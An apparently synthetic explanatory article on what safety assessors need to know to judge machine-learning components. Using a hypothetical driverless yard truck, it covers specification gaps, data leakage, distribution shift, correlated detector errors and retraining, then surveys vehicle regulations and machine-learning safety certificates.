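# Reviewer competence in machine-learning safety assessment

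## What a safety assessment is and who carries it out

Before a system that could injure people goes into service, someone other than its builders usually reviews its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call this review a safety assessment. The assessors, who may work inside or outside the developer's organization, judge whether the argument and evidence are sound.

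Many assessors trained in operations or conventional safety engineering. Vehicles, medical devices and factory machines now contain machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many assessors have little experience of how such software fails, and many machine-learning specialists have never analysed a hazard. Experts disagree about what an assessor, or a team of assessors, must know to judge a system that uses machine learning.

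### One truck, from hazard to decision

A hypothetical driverless truck moves containers around a yard. Its camera sends images to a neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from training on example images. When the network detects a pedestrian, a controller applies the brakes. These steps are taken from *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies.

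The engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways the truck could hurt someone, such as hitting a worker who steps out between two stacks, and look for causes: worn brakes, a dirty lens, a person the network fails to detect, a supervisor who sends a repair crew into a live lane. They rate how likely and how severe each outcome is, then choose safeguards, in this case a speed limit, a fence around most of the yard, and automatic braking for pedestrians.

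Each safeguard then needs a testable safety requirement. At 5 metres per second, with half a second between capturing an image and braking, the truck covers 2.5 metres before it starts to slow. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres to stop, for a total of 8.75 metres. The engineers add a margin and require the truck to detect any person in its path from at least 12 metres away, and to stop.

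They also have to say how reliable the braking must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Suppose the braking needs SIL 2. For a function in continuous use, that means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years of non-stop driving. Engineers can calculate such a figure for a relay that wears out at random. Mistakes in specification, design or operation, however, produce the same failure whenever the same conditions return. According to the standard's introduction (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2010), nobody can in general put a probability on these "systematic" failures. A developer may still claim the target after meeting all the standard's requirements, which include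 measures to avoid and control such mistakes. A network that misses people in a certain posture fails systematically, so an assessor can learn very little about that failure from the 114-year figure.

The evidence comes next, and consists of reliability calculations for the brakes, software test records, yard trials with dummies, and the network's error rate on images not used in its training. The safety case links each item to a claim, and the claims to the conclusion that the truck is safe enough in this yard. The assessor reads the safety case, looks for gaps, questions the engineers and writes a report. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, gives three possible recommendations: acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. A qualified acceptance might limit the truck to daylight running at half speed, at which it stops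 in under 3 metres, until the developer has done night trials.

The assessor should start before the truck is finished. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, suggests assessments at five points: after the requirements, after the design, after installation, after some experience in service, and after a modification. The only fixed rule is that assessment must come before anyone faces the hazard. The 61508 Association notes that leaving all the assessment to the end saves no work and produces findings too late to prevent rework. Retraining the truck's network on new images would reasonably count as a modification.

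### What machine learning changes

A learned component disrupts this sequence at the requirements step. For ordinary control software, engineers write down what the program must do, and a reviewer can check the code against that text. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, so developers collect thousands of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the network's settings until its output mostly agrees with the marks. The data take the place of the specification. Since nobody can collect data for every possible input, the National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an image between two training images will get an answer between theirs. Mathematical proof methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on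 testing.

Specification was a weak point long before machine learning. The 61508 Association attributes almost half of past serious incidents to errors in specification. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI components and the very different ones that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers therefore need other arguments to show that these components are safe. Someone assessing a truck with AI components has to judge such an argument without the settled norms that exist for brakes, and has to know, for instance, that a network trained in dry weather may do worse in rain.

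### Audit, assessment and the kinds of safety

An audit checks that people followed the required processes and that the required documents exist, while an assessment judges whether the system is safe. An auditor of the truck would ask whether the engineers held their design reviews and whether someone approved the test plan before the tests began. An assessor would ask whether 12 metres is the right distance and whether the trials show that the truck achieves it. IEC 61508 requires both, and assessors use what auditors collect. Auditors traditionally come from quality management, while an assessment, according to the 61508 Association, depends more on the technical competence of the person who does it.

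Safety work is divided by the source of the harm. Operational safety means managing risk in daily use through procedures, training, supervision and incident reporting. Its experts include yard managers, shift supervisors and accident investigators, who would worry about hazards such as a repair crew working in a lane still in use. Functional safety deals with harm from hardware and software faults, such as a brake valve that sticks or a controller that crashes, and draws on electrical, control and software engineers.

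Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, deals with harm from a system that works as built but performs inadequately. For example, the truck's camera, wiring and processor may all work correctly while the network misclassifies a crouching worker as a tarpaulin. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, comes from the car industry, and SOTIF specialists tend to be sensor and vehicle-test engineers. Most of what is new about a learned pedestrian detector falls under SOTIF, the area in which a reviewer from operations or classical functional safety is likely to have the least practice.

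### The bodies that review

Five kinds of body review systems of this sort, with very different powers.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review board, a standing group inside the developer | Any document or test the company can produce | Whether the system may enter testing or service, or change; its authority comes from management |
| Independent safety assessor, a person or team | Whatever access the contract or safety plan grants | Recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection |
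| Notified body or technical service, which a state designates to assess products before sale or approval | The technical file, samples and tests that the law prescribes | A notified body grants or refuses a certificate; a technical service reports to the authority that approves the vehicle |
| Regulator | Documents, site access and answers, under legal powers | Can halt dangerous work or prosecute; in some industries also grants licences |
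| External evaluator of AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Usually the access to the model that the developer agrees to | Reports findings; the developer usually decides on release |

The developer's own board would review the truck first, perhaps before any trial with people in the yard, and then an independent assessor would review it. The *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) defines the assessor's task as judging whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned application and whether the system satisfies them. It comes from the ISA Working Group, which several British engineering institutions support. An assessor who only compares test results with the 12-metre requirement has not judged whether that requirement is adequate. Evaluators of AI models mostly work on general-purpose systems such as chatbots, often with no defined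 application to assess against, and look for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

### What independence means

An assessor is independent to the extent that the people responsible for the system cannot influence the judgement. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels. The table that Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces from the 2010 edition sets the minimum, which rises from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation. SIL 2, the level of the truck's braking, requires an independent person or department, depending on the circumstances, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains the scale as protection against "self-confirmation bias" and reports that engineers on Intertek's training courses widely misunderstand it. Intertek sells independent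 assessments, so it has a commercial interest in stressing independence, but the table confirms that the standard requires it.

Independent assessors can come from inside the company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces an IEC answer under which an in-house group can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the development team. The IEC also warns that some companies may have to hire an outsider even when only an independent person is required. A small truck maker whose only machine-learning engineers built the network would probably have to do this, and could easily find someone independent who knows nothing about neural networks.

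### How safety engineering defines competence

In this field, competence means the knowledge, skill and experience needed to judge a given topic, backed by evidence. IEC 61508 first made it mandatory for assessors. The 2010 edition extended the requirement to everyone with a defined task in the safety work, as Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety* reported. Each person's competence must fit their specific duties, taking account of their responsibilities and the supervision they need. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* add that procedures for managing competence must cover refreshing and reassessing it. Generowicz (2013), in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, points out that the standard does not specify how to define or assess competence, and argues that the well-known functional safety certificates show only training and knowledge.

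The established British guide is *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator, issued with two professional bodies. Companies do not have to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. Under the guide, competent people should, among other things, know the hazards and failures of the equipment they are responsible for, and recognise and admit the limits of their own knowledge.

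The guide is strict about how far competence carries over. In its example, a programmer who is competent to write engine-management software for cars is not fully competent to write suspension software, even within the same industry, until they learn the particular failure modes and hazards of computer-controlled suspension. Moving from engine software to suspension software is surely a smaller step than moving from either to a neural network.

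Evidence of competence is a record of which criteria the person met and in what context, any restriction such as a need for supervision, how long the result is valid, and who made the judgement. In a sample entry, "John Smith" has experience designing software for industrial controllers but no specific expertise in shutdown systems. Under HSE's guidance, a certificate can reduce the work of assessing someone but cannot replace the assessment, because an exam straight after a course may show only short-term memory. The same rules apply to assessors, and a team must be competent as a whole as well as in each role. The ISA Working Group also asks for a written justification of the assessor's or team's competence before each assessment, with more rigour where the design is novel or untried.

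None of this specifies what the assessor of a learned component should know. A third edition of IEC 61508 may help a little. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue entry, lists more detailed competence requirements among the edition's changes and shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope on BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* page sorts AI software into three classes. The standard will apply directly to the first class, and to the second only together with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The third class appears only in a note about the hardware that runs it.

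Until then, the general rules have to suffice, and they depend heavily on people noticing what they do not know. The 61508 Association says the most serious shortcomings tend to be in areas that a project has not addressed at all, so an assessor needs enough breadth and depth of knowledge to see what is missing. It also warns that people who work beyond their experience often do not realise it. HSE describes how this can happen even to experienced people. When a new technology arrives, a competent person who works from habit can lose track of their own limits without realising it.

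## What reviewers trained in operational safety can miss in machine learning

A yard manager with twenty years of experience would make a useful reviewer of the driverless truck. She knows that drivers prop gates open on hot days and that the night shift takes shortcuts between the stacks, and both still matter when the truck drives itself. Her sense of how much a good test result proves is less dependable, because she developed it on machines and people, and a neural network fails differently from both.

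According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, assurance of conventional machines assumes that engineers can inspect a design and see how it affects behaviour. It also assumes that enough analysis and testing will find the faults, and that someone can then remove them. Large neural networks break these assumptions. Their errors are systematic in principle, but nobody can list the images that will cause them, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the errors as random. This only partly helps, because many of the usual methods for random failures trace a system's failure to a particular part, which is rarely possible with a network's error. The only repair is to change the data or the algorithm and train the network again.

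Experience of judging people can also mislead reviewers. An examiner who passes a lorry driver after an hour on the road can safely assume that someone who recognises a standing pedestrian will also recognise a crouching one, but a reviewer can't assume this of a neural network. The National Academies propose something like a driving test for self-driving cars, but add that physical test sites can never cover enough of the variation in real conditions, so developers would also need detailed simulations.

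Specialists disagree about how much of established safety practice still applies to machine learning. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, says that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though engineers must add methods for learned components. *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, an unpublished discussion paper by Osborne and Nicholson, calls the existing safety standards "no longer relevant" to technologies such as machine learning, and the existing frameworks for managing safety competence unfit for the new skills required. All of these researchers work at the University of York, and Osborne co-wrote both papers. The truck example fits the first paper's view better, because an assessor still has to check the truck's hazard list and stopping distance, neither of which depends on machine learning.

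The yard manager could ask the truck's developer sensible questions, get true answers, and still be more reassured than she should be.

### When examples are the specification

A reviewer asks whether a truck meets all its requirements, and the developer shows her a table with a passed test beside each one. That would be good evidence for the brakes. But the table has only one requirement for the neural network, "detect people in the truck's path", which doesn't specify whether a leg sticking out from behind a container counts as a person. The workers who labeled the training images decided that image by image, perhaps inconsistently.

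Engineers who work on *safety of the intended functionality* call this problem the "semantic gap". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, uses the term for the distance between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. The gap grows as the system and its surroundings become more complex, and as decisions pass from people to the machine. Adelard expects the designers' understanding of a requirement to differ in places from the version in the training data.

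Testing at the limits, which is good practice for ordinary software, also proves less about a neural network. A controller that works at −20°C and at 40°C will very probably work at 10°C, because engineers can follow what the program does between those temperatures. The truck's network might detect a person 12 metres away at dusk and another 2 metres away at noon, but miss a third 7 metres away on an ordinary afternoon. Adelard notes that AI algorithms have shown defects far from the edge cases where testers would expect them.

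A machine-learning reviewer would ask for the instructions given to the people who marked the images, and for examples on which they disagreed. The reviewer would then ask for a list of the variations the developer meant to cover, such as posture, clothing, light and how much of the body is visible, and the number of images showing each. The National Academies recommend specifying learned components in much this way. They also suggest having several teams write the data requirements independently, since close agreement between the teams is a good sign that the requirements are right.

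### Tests on familiar images

Suppose a developer sets aside a fifth of its images before training, and the trained network finds 99% of the people in them. If every image came from one yard in one dry summer, the test measured only how well the network works in that yard in a dry summer. Adelard points out that this kind of test shows that the model fits the data, but cannot reveal a deficiency that the training and test images share.

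Distribution shift is the usual name for a mismatch between training data and the conditions of use. The National Academies describe three causes: the training data may leave out some conditions of use, the data may come from a simulation that differs from reality, or the mix of conditions may change. A changed mix matters because training tends to reach a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases, so errors rise when those cases become common. Developers often meet this problem when they train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans.

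It would be better to ask where, when and with which camera the team took its test images, and then to request a test on images from this yard. A machine-learning reviewer would also ask how the truck would recognise conditions outside its training. Often a second learned component does this, and it makes errors of its own. Its developers can test it only on the unfamiliar conditions they thought of, and according to the National Academies, nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the truck will meet.

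A subtler fault is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. The yard manager asks whether the team kept the training and test images separate, and learns that a computer assigned each image to a set at random. This random assignment causes the leakage, even though it sounds careful. A camera that takes ten images a second produces long runs of nearly identical images, so the same worker, in the same jacket and in front of the same container, appears in both sets. The network can then score well on the test because it has already trained on almost the same images.

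A random split also hides shortcuts. Adelard describes how a network meant to find anomalies in X-rays could learn to recognise the hospital name printed on the image, if most of the positive examples came from one hospital. Test images from the same collection would carry the same name, so the network could score well without having learned to detect anomalies. Developers can also leak the test data themselves by checking the test score after every change and keeping whatever raises it.

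A reviewer who knows about leakage would ask whether the team kept whole drives, days or sites separate between the training and test data, and how often it had used the test set. The National Academies suggest checking for shortcuts by altering the background of an image and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

### Thirty thousand frames, sixty drives

Repetitive images weaken a test even when none of them leaks into the training data. In a hypothetical trial, a network misses nobody in 30,000 video frames that each show a person. If every frame is an independent test and the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01%. The developer can then report, as a 95% upper bound, that the network misses no more than about 1 frame in 10,000. For any trial without failures, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number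 of independent tests.

The frames, however, come from only 60 drives, with 500 frames in each. Suppose the cause of a miss, such as a grey jacket against grey concrete, lasts the whole drive, so the network misses the person in all 500 frames or in none. The trial then contains 60 independent tests, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/60, or 5% of drives. In a yard where the truck meets a person on 40 drives a day, a network with that miss rate would fail about twice a day. It would still have nearly a 1 in 20 chance of completing the trial without a miss.

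Real footage usually lies between these extremes, so a machine-learning reviewer would ask how many separate drives, days and people the frames cover. The Fraunhofer paper distinguishes the statistical strength of evidence from its validity, meaning whether it bears on the claim. Filming another 30,000 frames on the same 60 drives would appear to halve the bound but would add almost nothing to what anyone knows about the yard.

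### A good average and a bad night

In a second invented example, a system detects 99% of the 10,000 people in a test, which sounds reassuring. Of those people, 2% appear at night in the rain.

| Conditions | People | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All other conditions | 9,800 | 9,780 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

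Night rain accounts for 2% of the cases but 80% of the misses. If a wet winter raised that share of cases to 10%, the overall rate would fall from 99% to about 95.8% without any change to the network. The yard manager would recognize the danger as soon as she saw the table, because she knows that crews hurry in the rain and supervisors see less at night. But she has no particular reason to ask for the table, because when a mechanical part has a 99% rate, its failures are seldom concentrated like this.

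A machine-learning reviewer expects such weak spots, because ordinary training minimises the average error and a rare condition contributes little to that average. The reviewer would ask for results by condition, with the number of cases in each, because a rate based on few cases is uncertain. A test with 1,000 people would include only about 20 in night rain, and if the network found 12 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 36% to 81%. Sometimes the developer cannot provide these results because nobody recorded the weather with the images. The National Academies want developers to divide the conditions of use into scenarios from the start and to set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm.

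### Two detectors with the same blind spot

Reviewers trained in operational safety are used to relying on backups, and they can miss that two machine-learning detectors may fail on the same people. Suppose a yard manager asks what happens if a person-detection network misses someone, and the developer answers that a second detector from another supplier has been fitted. If each detector misses 1 person in 1,000, the pair will miss 1 in 1,000,000 only if their errors are independent.

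Functional-safety engineers know that one cause can disable two devices, so they look for a shared power supply, cable or piece of software. Two learned detectors may share none of these and still miss the same people, because of their training images or because some people are simply hard to see. In a third invented example, each detector misses 1 person in 1,000, but the second misses 30% of the people that the first one misses. The chance that both miss the same person is then 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the figure for independent detectors. The backup reduces the misses to about a third, not to the thousandth that the developer expected.

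Separate tests of the two detectors would not reveal this, since each still misses 1 person in 1,000. The developer has to run both on the same cases and count the cases that both miss, and a machine-learning reviewer would ask for that count. The test has to be large because the first detector would miss only about 100 people in 100,000, and only those 100 show how often the backup catches what the first detector misses.

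Adelard is cautious about easy ways of making detectors differ. Developers can train two copies of a network on different subsets of the data, or on the same data in a different order, but the effect is unpredictable, and any mistake in the requirements or the data affects both copies. The National Academies mention that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can work well when camera-based recognition fails. An assessor would still need to count how often the detectors fail together, because fog or a stack of containers can hide a person from more than one kind of sensor.

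### Confidence that nobody has checked

A network's confidence is a number it calculates, and may have little to do with how often the network is right. The yard manager could miss this when she asks what the truck does if it is unsure. The developer explains that it slows down whenever the network's confidence is below 90%, and she would expect a good driver to do the same. Adelard finds little evidence linking such scores to the probability of a correct output, and advises operators not to rely on them while the system is running.

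The National Academies are more hopeful. They argue that a safe system needs components with calibrated uncertainty, so that, for example, a network is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. They report that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided that the data closely match the conditions of use. Distribution shift therefore remains a problem. A network calibrated in dry daylight might report 90% confidence in night rain but be right only 70% of the time.

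A machine-learning reviewer would compare the network's reported confidence with its actual accuracy under each condition, and would closely examine the cases where it missed a person. A detector that misses someone often reports no object there at all, so there is no low confidence score to make the truck slow down.

### A small update

Six months later the developer wants approval for a new version. The team's only change was to add 2,000 night images to the training data. The program code is the same, and detection at night has improved. With most equipment, a reviewer would examine the altered part and whatever it affects, and would rely on the earlier evidence for the rest.

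Retraining can alter every setting in a network. Adelard reports that even a change in the order of the training data can significantly change the result, and concludes that any change to what goes into training will probably require a complete revalidation. Suppose the new version misses 80 people in the 10,000-person test where the old one missed 100. Thirty of those 80 could be people the old version detected, perhaps in bright sunshine, a condition nobody thought to test again. The yard trials with dummies, the count of joint misses and the check on confidence scores were all done on the old version, which is no longer in the truck.

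A reviewer should ask which version of the network produced each piece of evidence, and which cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. They should also ask about changes outside the network, because a new camera or a new colour of work jacket can make the old test images unrepresentative without any retraining. Adelard warns that keeping the evidence current may be feasible only for systems that change very little.

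### Models without a fixed job

General-purpose models are even harder to test. Suppose the yard also buys a large language model to schedule repair crews. This kind of system is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and operate other software. The yard manager asks how it did in tests, and the supplier reports a score of 95% on a workplace-safety benchmark, which is a standard set of questions.

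The exam included none of the yard's half-completed job sheets and no impatient supervisor insisting that a lane was clear. The National Academies list sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want, among the problems of such models. They also say a representative test is hard to design because only the training or test data define the situations a general-purpose model is meant for, and those data cover an almost endless range of topics. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, lists unstable benchmark scores and the difficulty of applying results to real-world conditions among the main sources of unreliability in language models.

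Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that fails a task in a bare chat window may succeed with better instructions, more attempts or access to other software, so failing a test for a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A machine-learning reviewer would ask for tests with the same instructions, documents and software connections that the yard will use, and would repeat them with the requests reworded. The reviewer would also ask how well the model performed when skilled testers tried to get the most out of it, and what it could do if someone connected it to the gate controls.

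### What machine-learning specialists miss

A specialist could ask all of these questions and still approve a dangerous truck. The truck has to detect people at 12 metres and needs 8.75 metres to stop, leaving a margin of 3.25 metres. At 5 metres per second and ten frames a second, it travels half a metre between frames, so seven missed frames in a row use up the margin. The specialist's report gives the share of frames in which the network misses someone, but the hazard analysis depends on how often the network misses seven frames in a row as a person comes within range. Working that out requires knowing how the misses cluster and how the truck brakes.

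A standard accuracy score also doesn't account for severity, so overlooking a person counts the same as overlooking a traffic cone. It may give false alarms little weight, but the yard manager knows that a truck that keeps braking for nothing can shift its load, and that annoyed staff will look for a way to switch the braking off.

Many specialists also define the system too narrowly. The National Academies write that machine-learning research has focused almost entirely on how components perform in isolation. Such a specialist might spend months raising detection from 99% to 99.5% in a lane that a fence could close to pedestrians, and never ask who cleans the camera or who tells the repair crew that a lane is in use. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes safety as a property of the whole system, and notes that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields often pay it little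 attention.

### Two communities that rarely meet

The most important finding of the National Academies' report is that machine learning and safety engineering differ in their methods, standards and cultures, and that the two communities must reconcile these differences. Machine-learning researchers do not generally model the whole system, write formal specifications or analyse failure modes and their effects. Safety standards require components that people can interpret and trace, which machine-learning researchers are still learning to build. The committee found "minimal interaction" between the two groups. It criticised machine-learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and described the safety-critical community as sceptical of AI models.

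In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the committee's chair, George Pappas, says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because accuracy is measured per image, whereas safety targets of that size are normally stated as dangerous failures per hour. The yard truck's SIL 2 target is also a thousand times less strict. The gap is still very large. If the truck met one person an hour, a network that detects 99% of people would miss someone about every 100 hours, against a target of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The committee concludes that engineers must design the rest of the system to cope with the network's errors, which requires understanding how it fails.

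The committee's account covers the state of knowledge up to the end of 2024 and rests largely on its members' expert judgement. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, held between June and August 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair treatment of particular groups, and none was an expert in safety or reliability engineering. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

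The interviews lasted about an hour. In the second half the interviewer introduced two methods of safety engineering, spending about five minutes on each, and asked how the participants would apply them to a system they had already assessed. One was failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, with a car tyre as the example. An analyst lists what each part should do and how it could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a priority. Failure to see a crouching worker might score 10 × 3 × 9 = 270, and a worn brake pad 10 × 3 × 2 = 60. (The paper's own description runs the detection scale the other way, which would give easily detected failures a higher priority. This is probably a slip, but a practised hazard analyst would notice it.)

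The other method was system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the interviewer explained using a new surgical technique as an example. The analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid, maps who or what controls what, and then looks for commands that would be dangerous if missing, wrong or badly timed. In the yard, this map would include the supervisor and the repair crew as well as the network.

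The participants liked the structure that both methods offered and could easily name ways their systems might fail. They had more trouble with a hazard analyst's first steps. One researcher said it was very hard to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system. Another said that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries inside it, so an analyst cannot list them part by part. The participants did not share a definition of the risks they were assessing, and asked whether to count the company's losses or the public's. Some could not score likelihood, and one researcher said nobody could tell whether a given harm was 10% or 90% likely. Several wondered how either method could work for a model with no defined application, a difficulty that experience in safety engineering would not remove.

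Rismani and colleagues call the study exploratory, and participants' first impressions after a five-minute introduction are weak evidence of how they would perform with proper training. Most of the companies were large multinationals, and the participants were more concerned with social harms than physical injury. An earlier study cited in the paper, based on interviews with eight practitioners, had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. In their larger study, Rismani and colleagues were more optimistic about the tools than about the companies, where product teams were rewarded for launching products and some ethics reviews were optional. One product manager thought that adopting the methods would mean hiring "an entirely new type of person".

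## The view that each assessor should hold the right qualifications

A regulator could try to close this gap by requiring people to prove that they understand both safety engineering and machine learning before they assess learned components. Surgeons and airline pilots work under similar rules. Vehicle law already sets conditions for individual safety assessors, so it offers a way to test the idea.

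### The case for qualifying each person

If the yard truck hits a worker whom its network should have detected, investigators will want to know who accepted the test results, and why. Under this view, they can find a named person who signed the assessment and had already shown that they understood such tests. That person can't claim that the training data were someone else's subject, so they have a good reason not to sign when the evidence is weak.

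A qualification also helps with assessors who don't know what they are missing, such as the yard manager when the developer told her about the random split of images. An exam that covered data leakage would have taught her about the problem or kept her from doing the assessment.

Another argument comes from international trade. In much of the world, a manufacturer needs a type approval from a government authority before it can sell a vehicle model. Under a 1958 UN agreement, whose revised text appears in a proposal by the European Commission (2015), countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation must accept approvals that other participating countries grant under its latest version. If one authority employs assessors who have never looked at a training set, the other countries must still accept its approvals, and manufacturers with weak evidence have a reason to apply there. A common minimum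 qualification for assessors would give those countries some protection. Officials can also check a foreign assessor's certificate much more easily than they can judge how well the assessor thinks.

### What vehicle law requires of assessors

Suppose the truck's maker wants to sell a road version that carries containers along a fixed route between the yard and a port. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) would apply, which covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes, in predefined areas and in car parks. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, inspects the maker's hazard analysis and test results, and then runs or witnesses further tests.

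Point 7.1 in Part 2 of the regulation's Annex III requires these assessors to have the necessary "technical and administrative knowledge". In particular, they must be competent to audit or assess against ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and ISO/PAS 21448, its specification for SOTIF. They must also be able to make the link with cybersecurity, but the clause does not mention machine learning. Assessors prove their competence with "appropriate qualifications or other equivalent training records", so a personal certificate is one option among several.

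The assessor's knowledge matters a great deal because the regulation requires the authority to spot-check the safety argument. Suppose the truck's safety case contains 200 claims, one of which depends on a test with leaked data, and the assessor examines ten. An assessor who picks at random has a 5% chance of examining the faulty claim, but one who knows how networks fail would probably turn to the test data early.

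*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation with effect from 24 March 2026, but in Annex III it replaced only a diagram and a paragraph about the manufacturer's suppliers and partners. It left point 7.1 as the Commission published it in 2022.

Most of the amendment concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The Commission wants to allow this in unlimited numbers, whereas the existing scheme for driverless vehicles permits at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The law still doesn't require assessors to know anything about machine learning. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the system can detect, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests, so an assessor may have to decide whether a toddler-sized dummy is small enough and whether stopping for it a few times proves much about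 real toddlers, who crouch and crawl.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its Annex 4 has almost the same competence clause and lists the same standards. The main difference is that assessors "should", rather than "shall", demonstrate their competence with qualifications or training records. In legal drafting "should" normally marks a recommendation, so assessors must have the knowledge but need not prove it this way.

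The annex is more demanding about the manufacturer's experts than about the assessor, who doesn't have to be a machine-learning specialist. The manufacturer's documents must show that the design drew on "expertise from all the system fields which are involved", and must describe how any continuously learning algorithm processes data. A company that builds a learned detector would presumably have to show that machine-learning specialists worked on it.

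Neither regulation does much to hold individual assessors accountable. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval. The EU's model assessment report ends with a signature for the technical service but has no entry for the assessor's qualifications. The Commission could easily add one, and investigators could then see who judged the evidence and what training they had.

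Both texts also use "operational safety" differently from how the yard manager would expect. They use it to cover risks from missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse, which is close to what engineers call SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality). Her twenty years of managing drivers and repair crews could therefore be mistaken on paper for experience in a subject she has never studied.

### Regulation 185 is not yet in force

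In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first global rules on vehicles that do all the driving themselves. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, explains that the rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply, and its approvals will be valid across the participating countries. The other version, a technical regulation, is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

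Under either version the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this mainly with a safety case and a safety management system, because the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. Deciding whether a safety case is sound takes more judgement than running a fixed pass-or-fail test, which a technician can do, so these rules make the competence of assessors more important than it was.

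Regulation 185, which sets global rules for driverless vehicles, is still a draft, according to the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object within six months, and it will enter into force on the day of adoption, which should be around 30 January 2027. As of early December 2026, no authority can grant an approval under it. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force roughly a month away.

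Paragraph 17 of the draft concerns the competence of approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces an exchange about the paragraph from a UN working party in January 2026. The Swiss representative asked whether it would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country, and the British representative answered that it would apply only to authorities that grant one. On that reading, a country that only accepts approvals has no duty under paragraph 17 and depends on the assessors of whichever authority the manufacturer chose. This strengthens the case for a common minimum standard of competence among the granting authorities.

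### Certificates in machine-learning safety

Assessors can already get a qualification in this subject. UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, certifies "autonomy safety professionals" with a specialism in machine learning. Its *UL Certified Autonomy Safety Professional Training In Machine Learning* describes a workshop on fitting learned components into the car industry's methods for functional safety and SOTIF. The reference material includes UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, and an early draft of ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety.

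Those subjects would fill much of the gap in point 7.1. But the workshop concentrates on how to develop learned components safely, and a person can be good at that without being good at finding flaws in someone else's argument. UL's description gives no prerequisites, exam format or period of validity, so an authority would have to ask UL what an applicant had done to earn the certificate.

UL Solutions publishes the names of its certificate holders in *UL Certified Autonomy Safety Professionals and eXperts*. In May 2026 the machine-learning list had 26 names, all at the "professional" level. Seventeen had renewal dates that had already passed, the oldest by nine months, and four more had dates in August and September. Three certificates ran until June 2028, so they evidently last for more than two years.

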